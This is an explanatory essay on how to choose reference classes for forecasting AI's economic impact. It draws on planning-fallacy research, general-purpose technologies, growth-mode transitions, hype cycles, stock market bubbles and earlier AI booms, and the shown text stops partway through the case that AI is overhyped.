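# Choosing a reference class for forecasting the impact of AI

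## What a reference class is and why the choice matters for AI

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. The share of those cases that had a given outcome is the base rate, and the simplest forecast for a new case is the base rate of its class. Insurers, doctors and transport planners routinely forecast this way. The method is much harder to apply to forecasting how much artificial intelligence will change the economy, because people compare AI with very different things: with earlier technologies that raised great expectations, with steam power and electricity, or with the arrival of farming and of industry. Some conclude that AI will add about a tenth of a percentage point a year to economic growth, and others that the economy will grow by 30% a year.

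### The inside view and the outside view

The case for forecasting from a reference class goes back to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. People planning a project mostly think about its steps, resources and likely obstacles. This is the inside view, a forecast made by reasoning about the particular case. The outside view leaves those details aside and starts from how similar cases turned out.

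*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story that Kahneman witnessed. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential. He had known the other teams' record when he made his own estimate, but had not used it. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

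Students also underestimate how long their work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the researchers closed their records had guessed 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of all 37 met their best guess, and more than half missed even the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

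In a later experiment in the same paper, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Students who only predicted when they would finish were 1.3 days too optimistic on average. Those who first recalled how close to a deadline they usually finish were still one day too optimistic. The bias disappeared only in a third group, who also described how they might come to finish this exercise at their usual time. But predictions in all three groups were typically off by about two days, early or late. Using the outside view this way removed the bias but did not make the forecasts more precise.

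Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for public works, where forecasts severely underestimate costs. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, and forecasts did not improve over the 70 years of data. Poor data or poor models don't explain this pattern, because they would produce errors in both directions, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. Flyvbjerg attributes the underestimates to optimism and, where promoters compete for public money, to deliberate understatement.

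His procedure has three steps: choose a class of finished projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within that distribution. The class for British road schemes held 172 projects. In 80% of them the overrun was 32% or less, so a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget adds 32% to the estimate, and £100 million becomes £132 million. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the corresponding figure for rail, 57%, to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. That figure came from past rail projects and didn't depend on the Edinburgh line's route, ground or trams. The promoters had added 25% for contingency and optimism to a base cost of £255 million, which gave about £320 million. Arup's estimate was £400 million, and the firm warned that even this was probably low for a project at such an early stage.

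This works because planners have many finished projects, because those projects resemble one another and the new one, and because somebody recorded both the forecast and the final cost. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) points out that railways that look nothing alike still tend to overrun in much the same way, and that this similarity is enough for prediction. Flyvbjerg's team could also check whether the risk of overrun was statistically similar within each category before treating the category as a class. Even so, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as "both art and science" and says the hardest part is finding projects with valid data.

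### The reference class problem

A passenger who wants to know the chance that a flight will crash can look up the crash rate for all airline flights, for flights by this make of aircraft, or for this airline's flights over the past ten years. The flight belongs to all three classes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the records show one crash in five million flights for all airlines, one in two million for this make, and none in 300,000 for this airline. All three counts are correct, but they give different answers, and the reference class problem is that the counts alone don't show which answer applies to this flight.

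Narrowing the class does not solve the problem. The airline's own record of 300,000 flights without a crash is weak evidence, even though it seems the closest match, because an airline with a crash rate of one in two million would most likely have the same record. If the passenger counts only flights that match this one in every respect, the class is empty.

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival accounts of probability also face versions of it, including the account that defines probability as a person's degree of belief. This matters for AI forecasts because any probability someone assigns to AI transforming the economy is a degree of belief. Proposed remedies include grouping cases by every feature that demonstrably affects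 the outcome, but demonstrating an effect requires data.

An insurer can manage the problem in practice because it makes thousands of forecasts and finds out which groupings predicted well. Forecasters can't test reference classes for AI this way, because AI will arrive only once.

### Three classes for AI

Some people compare AI with hyped technologies, meaning those that many informed contemporaries expected to transform the economy, whether or not they did. They then ask how often such expectations proved right. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a think tank's guide to the debate, includes the question of why this hype cycle would differ from earlier ones. Someone who thinks most of the earlier hopes failed will expect growth to stay about where it is. The economist Daron Acemoglu is the best-known person who expects this. According to the newsletter essay *AI's phony war?*, he estimates that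 AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He bases this estimate on assumptions about how widely firms adopt AI, not on a count of past hypes, so he shares the conclusion of this comparison more than its reasoning.

Economists more often compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI appears to have all of these characteristics. On this view, AI should add noticeably to productivity growth for many years, though perhaps after a long wait. How quickly new technology takes effect is a classic point of debate about past industrial revolutions, according to an article in an IMF magazine (2025). The Princeton researchers Arvind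 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold this view. *Lab vs. Life* reports that they accept that AI may transform the economy and expect this to take decades. The economist Robin Hanson, who modelled past jumps in the growth of the world economy, also puts today's AI in this class in the post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" is short for general-purpose technology).

The most dramatic comparison is with those jumps. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate, such as the farming era or the industrial era, and a growth-mode transition is the change to a much faster one. Anyone who puts AI in this class expects the growth rate to multiply. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.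 Many people who use the term consider such a transition a real possibility, though the definition itself does not predict one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which quotes Karnofsky, suggests that growth could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, 20 to 30% a year. The reasoning is that an economy can accumulate computers but not more human brains per person, so if computers do all the essential thinking, the supply of human labour no longer limits output.

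### How far apart the forecasts are

Growth rates make these expectations look closer than they are. Doubling times show the gap better. If output grows at a rate *g* each year, it doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

years. At 2% a year that is 35 years, and at 30% it is 2.6 years. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend a similar exercise: decide how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then work out the growth rate that this requires. They suspect that most people would end up with far lower rates than if they had started from the rate. Their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5%, against about 2% now, and they call even that "massive".

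*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns published forecasts into scenarios for the world economy. The lowest scenario adds 0.12 percentage points to trend annual growth of 2.07%. The highest follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The table shows the effect of such rates if they held for 15 years.

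| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after 15 years | Where the rate comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | roughly the present rate |
| 2.2% | 32 years | 1.4 times | lowest scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | within the baseline of Moll and Imas |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 12 times | a scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* in which machines can fully replace labour |
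| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | Aschenbrenner |

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, a definition quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff involves growth at more than nine times the present rate. According to *AI's phony war?*, the US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth of under 2% a year for the next decade.

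Comparing AI to an industrial revolution does not produce a forecast until someone specifies which revolution and what they are measuring. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) projects the economy once as if AI were another wave of computing and once as if it were another industrial revolution. To estimate the effect of an industrial revolution, it compares the growth of world output per head before and after two of them. Growth rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the revolution of about 1870 to 1914, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the digital revolution after 1970. Crediting the whole rise to technology is generous, because so much else happened in those years. The rate roughly doubled each time. Another doubling would bring it to 5%, and output per head would then double every 14 years. That would be an enormous change, but still far below 30% growth.

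### Why the choice needs an argument

AI lacks the conditions that made the method work for theses and tramways. A forecaster who compares AI with growth-mode transitions has only farming, industry and perhaps one or two others, depending on the count, whereas Flyvbjerg had 172 roads. The classes available for AI have too few members for the kind of test that justified the British categories, and those members differ greatly from one another. Their outcomes often have to be reconstructed, since there were no national accounts when farming began. Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends the outside view for tasks broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Hanson have long disputed whether AI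 meets that condition.

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes a "uniqueness bias": planners see their projects as more singular than they are, learn little from other people's, and underestimate the risks. Forecasters may be making the same mistake if they decide that AI is unlike anything before it, dismiss the history of electricity, and rely on the inside view alone. But researchers could show that the planners were wrong because they had records of hundreds of finished projects that had each seemed unique to the people in charge. There is no comparable record for AI that would show whether the claim of uniqueness is a bias or an accurate description.

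According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an unbiased inside view of a project should either agree with the outside view or come with clear evidence for the difference. This is a sensible rule for projects, but it can't be applied directly to AI because there are three outside views rather than one.

Recent economic data don't settle the choice of reference class either. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* estimates that US productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just under its long-run average. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only small effects on productivity growth so far, and Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees signs of a gain but calls it debatable and not large. We could see the same data if AI were going to disappoint, if it were like electricity in its early years, or if the economy were shortly to enter a much faster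 growth mode. A forecaster who prefers one of these comparisons therefore has to argue that AI shares features with the members of that class and that those features produced their outcomes.

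## Stating the outcome and the rule for membership

Flyvbjerg's planners could look up past cost overruns because everyone agreed on what an overrun was. AI forecasters often predict an outcome that nobody could look up this way, most commonly "transformative AI".

### Why "transformative" is a poor target

Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI compares its effect with that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He later published forecasts on his blog Cold Takes, giving transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Anyone scoring those forecasts would have to decide which changes are "comparable" to the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) examines Karnofsky's definition and three others and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. One of them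 requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but does not specify what makes a change radical.

Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition misunderstand it. They have often heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. The forecast date is also ambiguous. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2036, but Muehlhauser explains that by then the effects might only have become more or less inevitable, and might come later.

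In 2020 members of an online forum asked Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, how likely AI was to be at least as transformative this century as the industrial revolution was. He replied that even with a video recording of the future of AI, he might have a lot of trouble labelling the decade in which this happened. The industrial revolution stands out mainly because income per head began to grow at a consistently higher rate. The late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries probably brought greater technological change, but without such a clear break in the trend. AI could likewise bring great change that is hard to date.

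The forum also asked Garfinkel whether AI would matter as much as electricity. He restated the question in terms of a quantity, asking whether an economist in 2100 would agree that AI had contributed at least as much to American productivity growth between 2010 and 2100 as electricity had between 1900 and 1940. He put the probability at 50 to 75%. The answer still depends on an economist's judgement, but the question is specific enough for two forecasters to identify what they disagree about.

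### The question and its three ranges

The same kind of question can work for all three comparisons. How many percentage points a year will AI add to productivity growth in the leading economies during its strongest decade up to 2050? An effect under 0.3 points is small, 0.3 to 3 points is moderate, and over 3 points is large.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts by banks, international bodies and researchers. The table places some of them in the three ranges.

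| Effect | Points added per year | Forecasts in Cunningham's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | under 0.3 | Acemoglu, 0.07; Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.15 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 3 | OECD, 0.4 to 1.3; Goldman Sachs, 1.5; Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2.8 |
| Large | over 3 | Korinek and Suh, 18; a model from the research group Epoch, 30 |

No forecast in the list falls between 2.8 and 18, so moving the upper boundary within that gap wouldn't change how any of them is classed. The two highest figures are rates of total growth, but subtracting the present 2 or 3% leaves both well within the top range. Ege Erdil, who led the work on Epoch's model, says he doesn't personally expect growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years.

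Many forecasts on the list are close to the lower boundary, so the definition of productivity can change how they are classified. Here it means output per hour worked. Many economists instead forecast growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour, capital and land. Gains in output per hour are usually larger, because firms also invest more when technology improves. Cunningham reports that Aghion and Bunel multiply gains in total factor productivity by about 1.5 to convert them into gains in output per hour. A study for the European Central Bank forecasts that AI will add 0.29 points to total factor productivity growth, which would be classified as a small effect without conversion but as a moderate one when converted to 0.44 points.

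According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 2% a year after the Second World War, and the computing boom of the late 1990s raised the rate by 0.6 points. A similar boost from AI would be a moderate effect. A large one would mean that AI alone added more than the entire post-war rate, though growth could still be far below the 30% a year that the researcher Tom Davidson uses as the threshold for explosive growth.

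The question is about the strongest decade because an average over a longer period can hide a temporary boost, and nobody knows when the boost will come. In the Penn Wharton forecast, AI's contribution peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades. A late acceleration would still show up in the average. If the economy grew by 2% a year for eight years and 30% a year for the last two before 2050, growth over the decade would average about 7%, 5 points above the old rate. But a boost that began after 2050 would not count.

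National accounts don't directly show AI's effect on productivity growth, because that depends on how fast productivity would have grown without AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for forecasts of total growth, which statistical agencies publish. The survey's median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 1.7% in a typical long-run official or private projection. Even if AI accounts for the whole difference of 0.8 percentage points, its effect is moderate.

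The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median forecast for GDP growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. The economists also expected labour force participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, so output per worker would grow about half a percentage point a year faster than these GDP figures suggest. Even with that adjustment, the economists' forecast is in the moderate range, while the AI experts' forecast is large.

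### What the measure leaves out

Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but did little for productivity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them as an example of a technology that transforms one domain without becoming general-purpose, and suggest that AI surveillance or autonomous weapons could do the same. Either might entrench an authoritarian government or change how wars start while having little effect on productivity.

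Productivity growth could also give no warning of human extinction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's main expectation, that growth will be about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Until then, the data would show a moderate effect at most. Someone mainly concerned about catastrophe therefore needs a separate forecast for it.

Some benefits have no price or are hard for statisticians to measure. The Penn Wharton forecast leaves out new products and improvements in quality. Cunningham's table has a column for consumer surplus, the value people get from goods beyond what they pay, and 13 of the column's 14 entries are "not discussed". Productivity growth also doesn't show who gains. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with 18% growth, wages fall by about 85%.

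### The industrial revolution on this scale

The industrial revolution in Britain would not have counted as a large effect for decades, though many people would expect it to. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, starts his account in 1770, just after James Watt patented his steam engine. Output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year over the next 60 years, and by 1820 it was only 16% above its 1770 level. If new technology had caused all of that growth, its effect would have been barely moderate. Steam can account for little of that growth, because in Crafts's account the steam age began only after 1830.

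Growth then picked up, but stayed well below 3%. Crafts's figures imply that output per worker rose by roughly 1% a year between 1840 and 1850. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) that total factor productivity in England rose by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The difference is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is on the boundary between small and moderate. In a later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts also finds a gradual acceleration and no "take-off".

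Growth at these rates changed the world because it continued. Garfinkel quotes the economist David Weil, who points out in a textbook that growth was not especially fast during the industrial revolution and did not slow down when it ended. A measure that stops in 2050 leaves out any growth after that date. If AI is starting a change as slow as Britain's, the correct forecast up to 2050 is a small or barely moderate effect, however important AI looks in 2200.

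People who expect a large effect by analogy with the industrial revolution must therefore be relying on the proportional change in growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England's growth rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. The same multiple would raise an economy's growth from 2% to about 5%, an increase of about 3 percentage points. They must also assume that the change would happen much faster this time, since it took two centuries in England.

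### Settling membership before the outcome

A forecaster must be able to tell whether a technology belongs in a reference class for AI without knowing how it turned out, just as planners know that a project is a road before anyone knows what it will cost. Otherwise, nobody can say whether AI belongs today, and the way the class was drawn up partly determines the base rate. If the Israeli curriculum expert had recalled only the teams that finished, the expert would have left out the most important part of the record, the teams that didn't finish.

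The class of hyped technologies passes this test, because historians can learn what people expected of a technology from documents written at the time. AI clearly belongs to the class. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called it more profound than fire or electricity, which is evidence of hype whether or not he turns out to be right.

Whether a technology counts as general-purpose depends partly on its later success. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a definition under which such a technology "initially has much scope for improvement" and eventually comes to have many uses, wide adoption and many spillovers into other fields. An observer can judge only the scope for improvement early on. Historians' lists therefore omit technologies that looked equally promising at first but stayed in a few niches. The average effect of the listed technologies is probably too high a forecast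 for one that has shown only the early signs. The lists are still useful, because the definition requires wide use but doesn't specify how much productivity must rise. A fairer class would contain every technology that had reached AI's present stage of adoption and improvement, including those that later stalled.

Growth-mode transitions fail the test completely, because a transition is by definition a large and lasting rise in the growth rate. Growth therefore rose in 100% of transitions, but that figure is no evidence about AI. A forecaster can put AI in the class only after concluding that it will speed up the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their highest level of transformative AI by its *potential* for effects on this scale, and they accept that nobody can be certain in advance which systems will have such effects. AI can therefore qualify before the effects arrive, but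 the definition includes no way to check whether a system has that potential.

### Periods or technologies

A forecaster can avoid the circularity by dividing history into equal periods and calculating the share in which a transition began. Every period counts, whatever happened in it. But the result is the chance of a transition from any cause, so the forecaster still has to judge how likely AI is to be that cause. The length of the periods also matters, since a century of farming contained far less economic growth than a century of industry.

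Historians also disagree about when the industrial transition began. The traditional date is around 1800, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth in England started in 1600, and they cite other researchers who see slow growth in income per person from as early as 1270. There may even be no separate transitions to count, if growth has accelerated continuously throughout history. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that a very crude analysis puts the industrial transition almost perfectly on a long-run trend of accelerating growth, though the organisation says it has not investigated the question.

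The other repair is to count candidate technologies and ask how many brought about a transition. This is closer to the question about AI, but the answer depends on which technologies count as causes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list eight general-purpose technologies since 1770: steam power, factories, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet. The share is one in eight if steam alone caused the industrial revolution, and three in eight if factories and railways count as causes too. It could also be zero, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any technology has brought about change on this scale by itself. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on Epoch's growth model, argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the industrial revolution came from many simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and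 cities.

Shares calculated from this list are also too high to apply to new technologies, because the list starts in 1770, just as the industrial revolution was getting under way, and includes only technologies that spread widely. A proper count would add earlier candidates that produced no transition and later ones that stalled. Some of those would also be disputed. For example, Bouscasse and colleagues name printing among the possible causes of the growth that began in 1600, so it may not be a failure even though it looks like one.

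Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be a method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robot learning, rather than a single technology. If transitions come from clusters, AI might be more likely to cause one than the typical entry on a list of single inventions.

### The classes overlap

Electricity raised great expectations and became general-purpose, so it belongs in two of the classes. Steam belongs in all three because it drew huge investment during the British railway boom of the 1840s, spread across industry, and at least helped start the industrial growth mode. Nuclear power also raised great expectations in the 1950s but never became general-purpose.

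A technology can be both hyped and general-purpose, so evidence that people hype AI doesn't count against its being general-purpose. A general-purpose technology can also help start a growth-mode transition. AI could therefore belong to all three classes, and the probabilities that it belongs to each can add up to more than 100%. But class weights must add up to 100%, because each weight is the probability that the class is the right guide to AI's effect. The classes also overlap, so their records aren't independent. If electricity raises the success rate of both hyped and general-purpose technologies, a forecaster who finds both rates encouraging has counted electricity's success twice.

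## Counting hyped technologies

A forecaster can count hyped technologies by searching old speeches, newspapers, share prospectuses and government plans for technologies that many informed people expected to transform the economy. A technology doesn't qualify if only the people selling it were excited about it. The class also excludes broader beliefs that a new world is coming, which needn't involve a technology.

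In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear reactors now supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and customers still pay for it by the unit. In the 1960s several governments paid for supersonic airliners. The US Congress stopped funding the American one in 1971. Concorde, the British and French one, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service. Supersonic travel's place in the class is debatable, since its backers mostly expected it to transform flying.

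Railways, electricity and the internet raised hopes at least as high, and all three transformed the economy. For other technologies, such as virtual reality and blockchain (the shared ledger behind Bitcoin), it is too early to tell. Counting them as failures makes the success rate too low if some succeed later, but leaving them out makes it too high if most eventually fail.

### Gartner's hype cycle

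Since 1995, the consulting firm Gartner has published a chart that places emerging technologies on a curve it calls the hype cycle. On this curve, publicity raises expectations for a new technology to a "peak of inflated expectations". When products disappoint, expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary firms use the technology. According to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), Jackie Fenn, the analyst who devised the chart, described a backlash that lasts until somebody gets the technology right, followed by mass adoption.

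If every technology followed this curve, a slump in enthusiasm would be good news. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, complains that blockchain advocates have used the curve this way. He points out that during the trough, nobody has evidence that a technology will recover. He also traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity peaks well before a technology becomes useful but never assumed that every technology gets that far. Gartner now has a category for technologies that become "obsolete before plateau", and it grants in its description of the method that "some fall off along the way".

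The curve is difficult to test because Gartner's analysts decide where each technology goes on it. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they use stock market activity, mentions in the media and enquiries from clients. The length of the cycle is also loosely defined. Gartner describes three to five years as a common time to pass through it, while the Gartner analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years. A technology that has been in the trough for a decade could therefore have failed or still be on schedule to recover.

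In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a review of the old hype cycle charts, found none, and wrote one. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the opening, which discusses the first chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had since become so common that nobody remarked on it, while "emergent computing" had vanished. Speech recognition seemed almost mature in 1995 but took decades longer to get there.

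Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of his review, adds that many technologies died and that others made progress unnoticed. People overlooked some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. Mullany suggests that the cycle feels true because people are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest.

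His review depends on one reader's judgement of what became of each entry, and the charts are a poor record. Gerard notes that technologies disappear from them between editions, and that smartphones first appeared in 2006 already on the slope, without having been at the peak. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, checked more formally by searching Gartner's own technology databases for the predicted pattern, and found inconsistencies with its reports. They still think peaks, disappointments and recoveries are worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's curve. Neither review gives the share of hyped technologies that became general-purpose, but both undermine the idea that a slump normally leads to success.

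AI's place on the chart is therefore weak evidence about its future. Gartner (2024) judged that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had passed the peak. The magazine Prospect reports that the same chart showed it two to five years from the plateau. But another Gartner analyst had already told Fortune (2016) that machine learning was at peak hype. Generative AI is a form of machine learning, so Gartner placed much the same field at or just past the peak twice in eight years.

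### Losing money, arriving late and never mattering

Someone who calls a technology overhyped may mean that investors will lose money, that the technology will arrive later than promised, or that it will never matter much. These claims have different implications for productivity. Investors can lose everything on a technology that later raises productivity for decades, and a delay changes the forecast used here only if it pushes the gains past 2050.

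The internet boom of the late 1990s ruined many investors. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, describes eToys, an online toyshop whose revenue for all of 1999 was $30 million, about what Toys "R" Us took in a single day. Yet in February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, and 13 months later eToys shut down. The NASDAQ, a share index with many technology companies, rose about fivefold between August 1995 and March 2000, then lost 77% of its value by September 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until 2018. Investors correctly expected much of shopping to move online, but they misjudged how soon this would happen and which companies would profit.

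Relative to the British economy, the Railway Mania of the 1840s was several times the size of the dot-com bubble. Many shareholders lost a lot of money, but the railways remained.

The economist Randall Morck (2021) argues that society can gain from manias. Inventors capture only a small part of the benefit of their inventions, so firms normally invest too little in new technology. A mania makes up some of the shortfall, even though the last investors to join earn little. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) recalls that the dot-com crash left San Francisco and its surroundings with cheap offices, cheap servers and many people who had learned to program. Venture capitalists now make a similar argument about AI, though they have an obvious interest in other people believing it. In *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that two of them told a conference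 that "bubbles are good for innovation".

A bubble can also set a technology back. In the spring of 1882, investors in London rushed into companies that planned to install the electric arc lamps of the American inventor Charles Brush. In five months, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May, shares in the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days. After the bubble, and under lobbying from gas companies, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light. London lacked widespread electric lighting well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it.

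Cleveland, where Brush had first demonstrated his lamps, had no such bubble. A small circle of wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly kept their shares, so there was little trading. The London exchange listed small companies and let buyers wait two weeks before paying. Goldfarb and Kirsch use the two cities to show that the rules of a stock market can determine whether speculation breaks out. The technology was the same in both cities, so a forecaster couldn't have learned much about the future of electricity from the London crash.

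### Bubbles among important inventions

Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know why only some technologies attract bubbles. They took 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970 from research on long waves, which are decades-long swings in economic activity. They read newspapers of the time to see what investors and the public believed about each one, and later tested their explanation on 30 newer technologies. They count a boom and bust as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors joined in and a recognisable story about the technology circulated.

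Goldfarb and Kirsch find booms and busts in radio and, to a lesser degree, in television and the telephone. They find no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health, and no boom and bust in lasers or polyester. Four conditions make a bubble more likely, and the technology's eventual importance is not among them. The conditions are that nobody knows who will profit, investors can buy shares in companies that depend only on the new technology, the technology makes a good story, and inexperienced people have access to the market.

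In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues tested for bubbles in the share prices of firms that had brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000. They found bubbles in about 73% of cases, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, and better-known innovations had larger ones. The sample depends heavily on how "major" is defined. An earlier version of the paper, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), used a stricter standard, which only 16 innovations met.

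It would be easy to read the 73% as the chance that a hyped technology succeeds. But the researchers began with innovations that had already proved important and asked how many had bubbles. A forecaster looking at AI needs to begin with technologies that raised great expectations and ask how many proved important. The study leaves out a necessary number, which is how many unimportant technologies also had bubbles. If that number is *F*, and about 37 of the 51 major innovations had bubbles, then the share of bubbles that formed around something important is

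37 / (37 + *F*).

With 37 forgotten failures the share is 50%, and with 333 it is 10%. Nobody has counted *F*, and failed technologies are hard to count because fewer companies survive from them and fewer historians write about them.

The 73% can't serve as a base rate, but it means that most major innovations had a bubble, so a bubble is no argument against a technology's importance.

### AI's earlier booms

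AI's own record is a much narrower reference class. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for a British research council, and Britain cut most of its support for AI research. American military funding shrank around the same time.

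Funding returned in the early 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. Japan began a ten-year national project to build computers for AI in 1982. The programs proved expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and funding fell again. Researchers call these two slumps "AI winters". The excitement about machine learning that Gartner's analyst described in 2016 did not end in a third winter, and the present boom grew out of the same methods.

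The AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s can count as two failures, one or none, depending on the question. If the question is whether AI ever transforms the economy, AI is a single technology whose outcome is still unknown, and the winters were delays. If the question is whether a boom in AI leads to large economic effects within about 25 years, both booms count as failures. The forecast up to 2050 is closer to the second question.

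The choice makes some difference to the numbers. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating a success rate from very few cases:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before the first case. It gives a 50% chance of success with no completed cases, 33% after one failure, and 25% after two. The two earlier AI booms should probably count as fewer than two full failures. The same research community made similar promises both times, and if both booms failed because computers were too slow, the second failure adds little to the first. Also, today's systems learn from data, whereas expert systems relied on rules that people wrote by hand, so both failures may be poor guides to the present.

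In the wider class of hyped technologies, AI should count at most once. Britain had railway booms in the 1830s and the 1840s, and a forecaster who counts AI's booms separately would have to do the same for railways. Dividing a boom into episodes also has no natural stopping point. The strategist Dhaval Joshi told Fortune (2026) that the present AI boom is a "rolling sequence of bubbles", in which one part of the market inflates as another collapses. On his view, the last few years alone could count as several cases.

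### The case that AI is overhyped

In *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, an episode of the podcast Plain English with Derek Thompson, the investor Paul Kedrosky argues that AI is plainly a bubble. The strongest version of the case compares investment in AI with its returns. A September 2025 Slashdot article put that year's commitments to just eight AI infrastructure projects at over $1 trillion, and quoted analysts at the consulting firm McKinsey on a $7 trillion race to build data centres. A widely reported MIT study found that 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI had failed to deliver meaningful returns. The newsletter writer Nate, who cites the study, says companies had spent $35 to 40 billion on the technology and got almost nothing in return.

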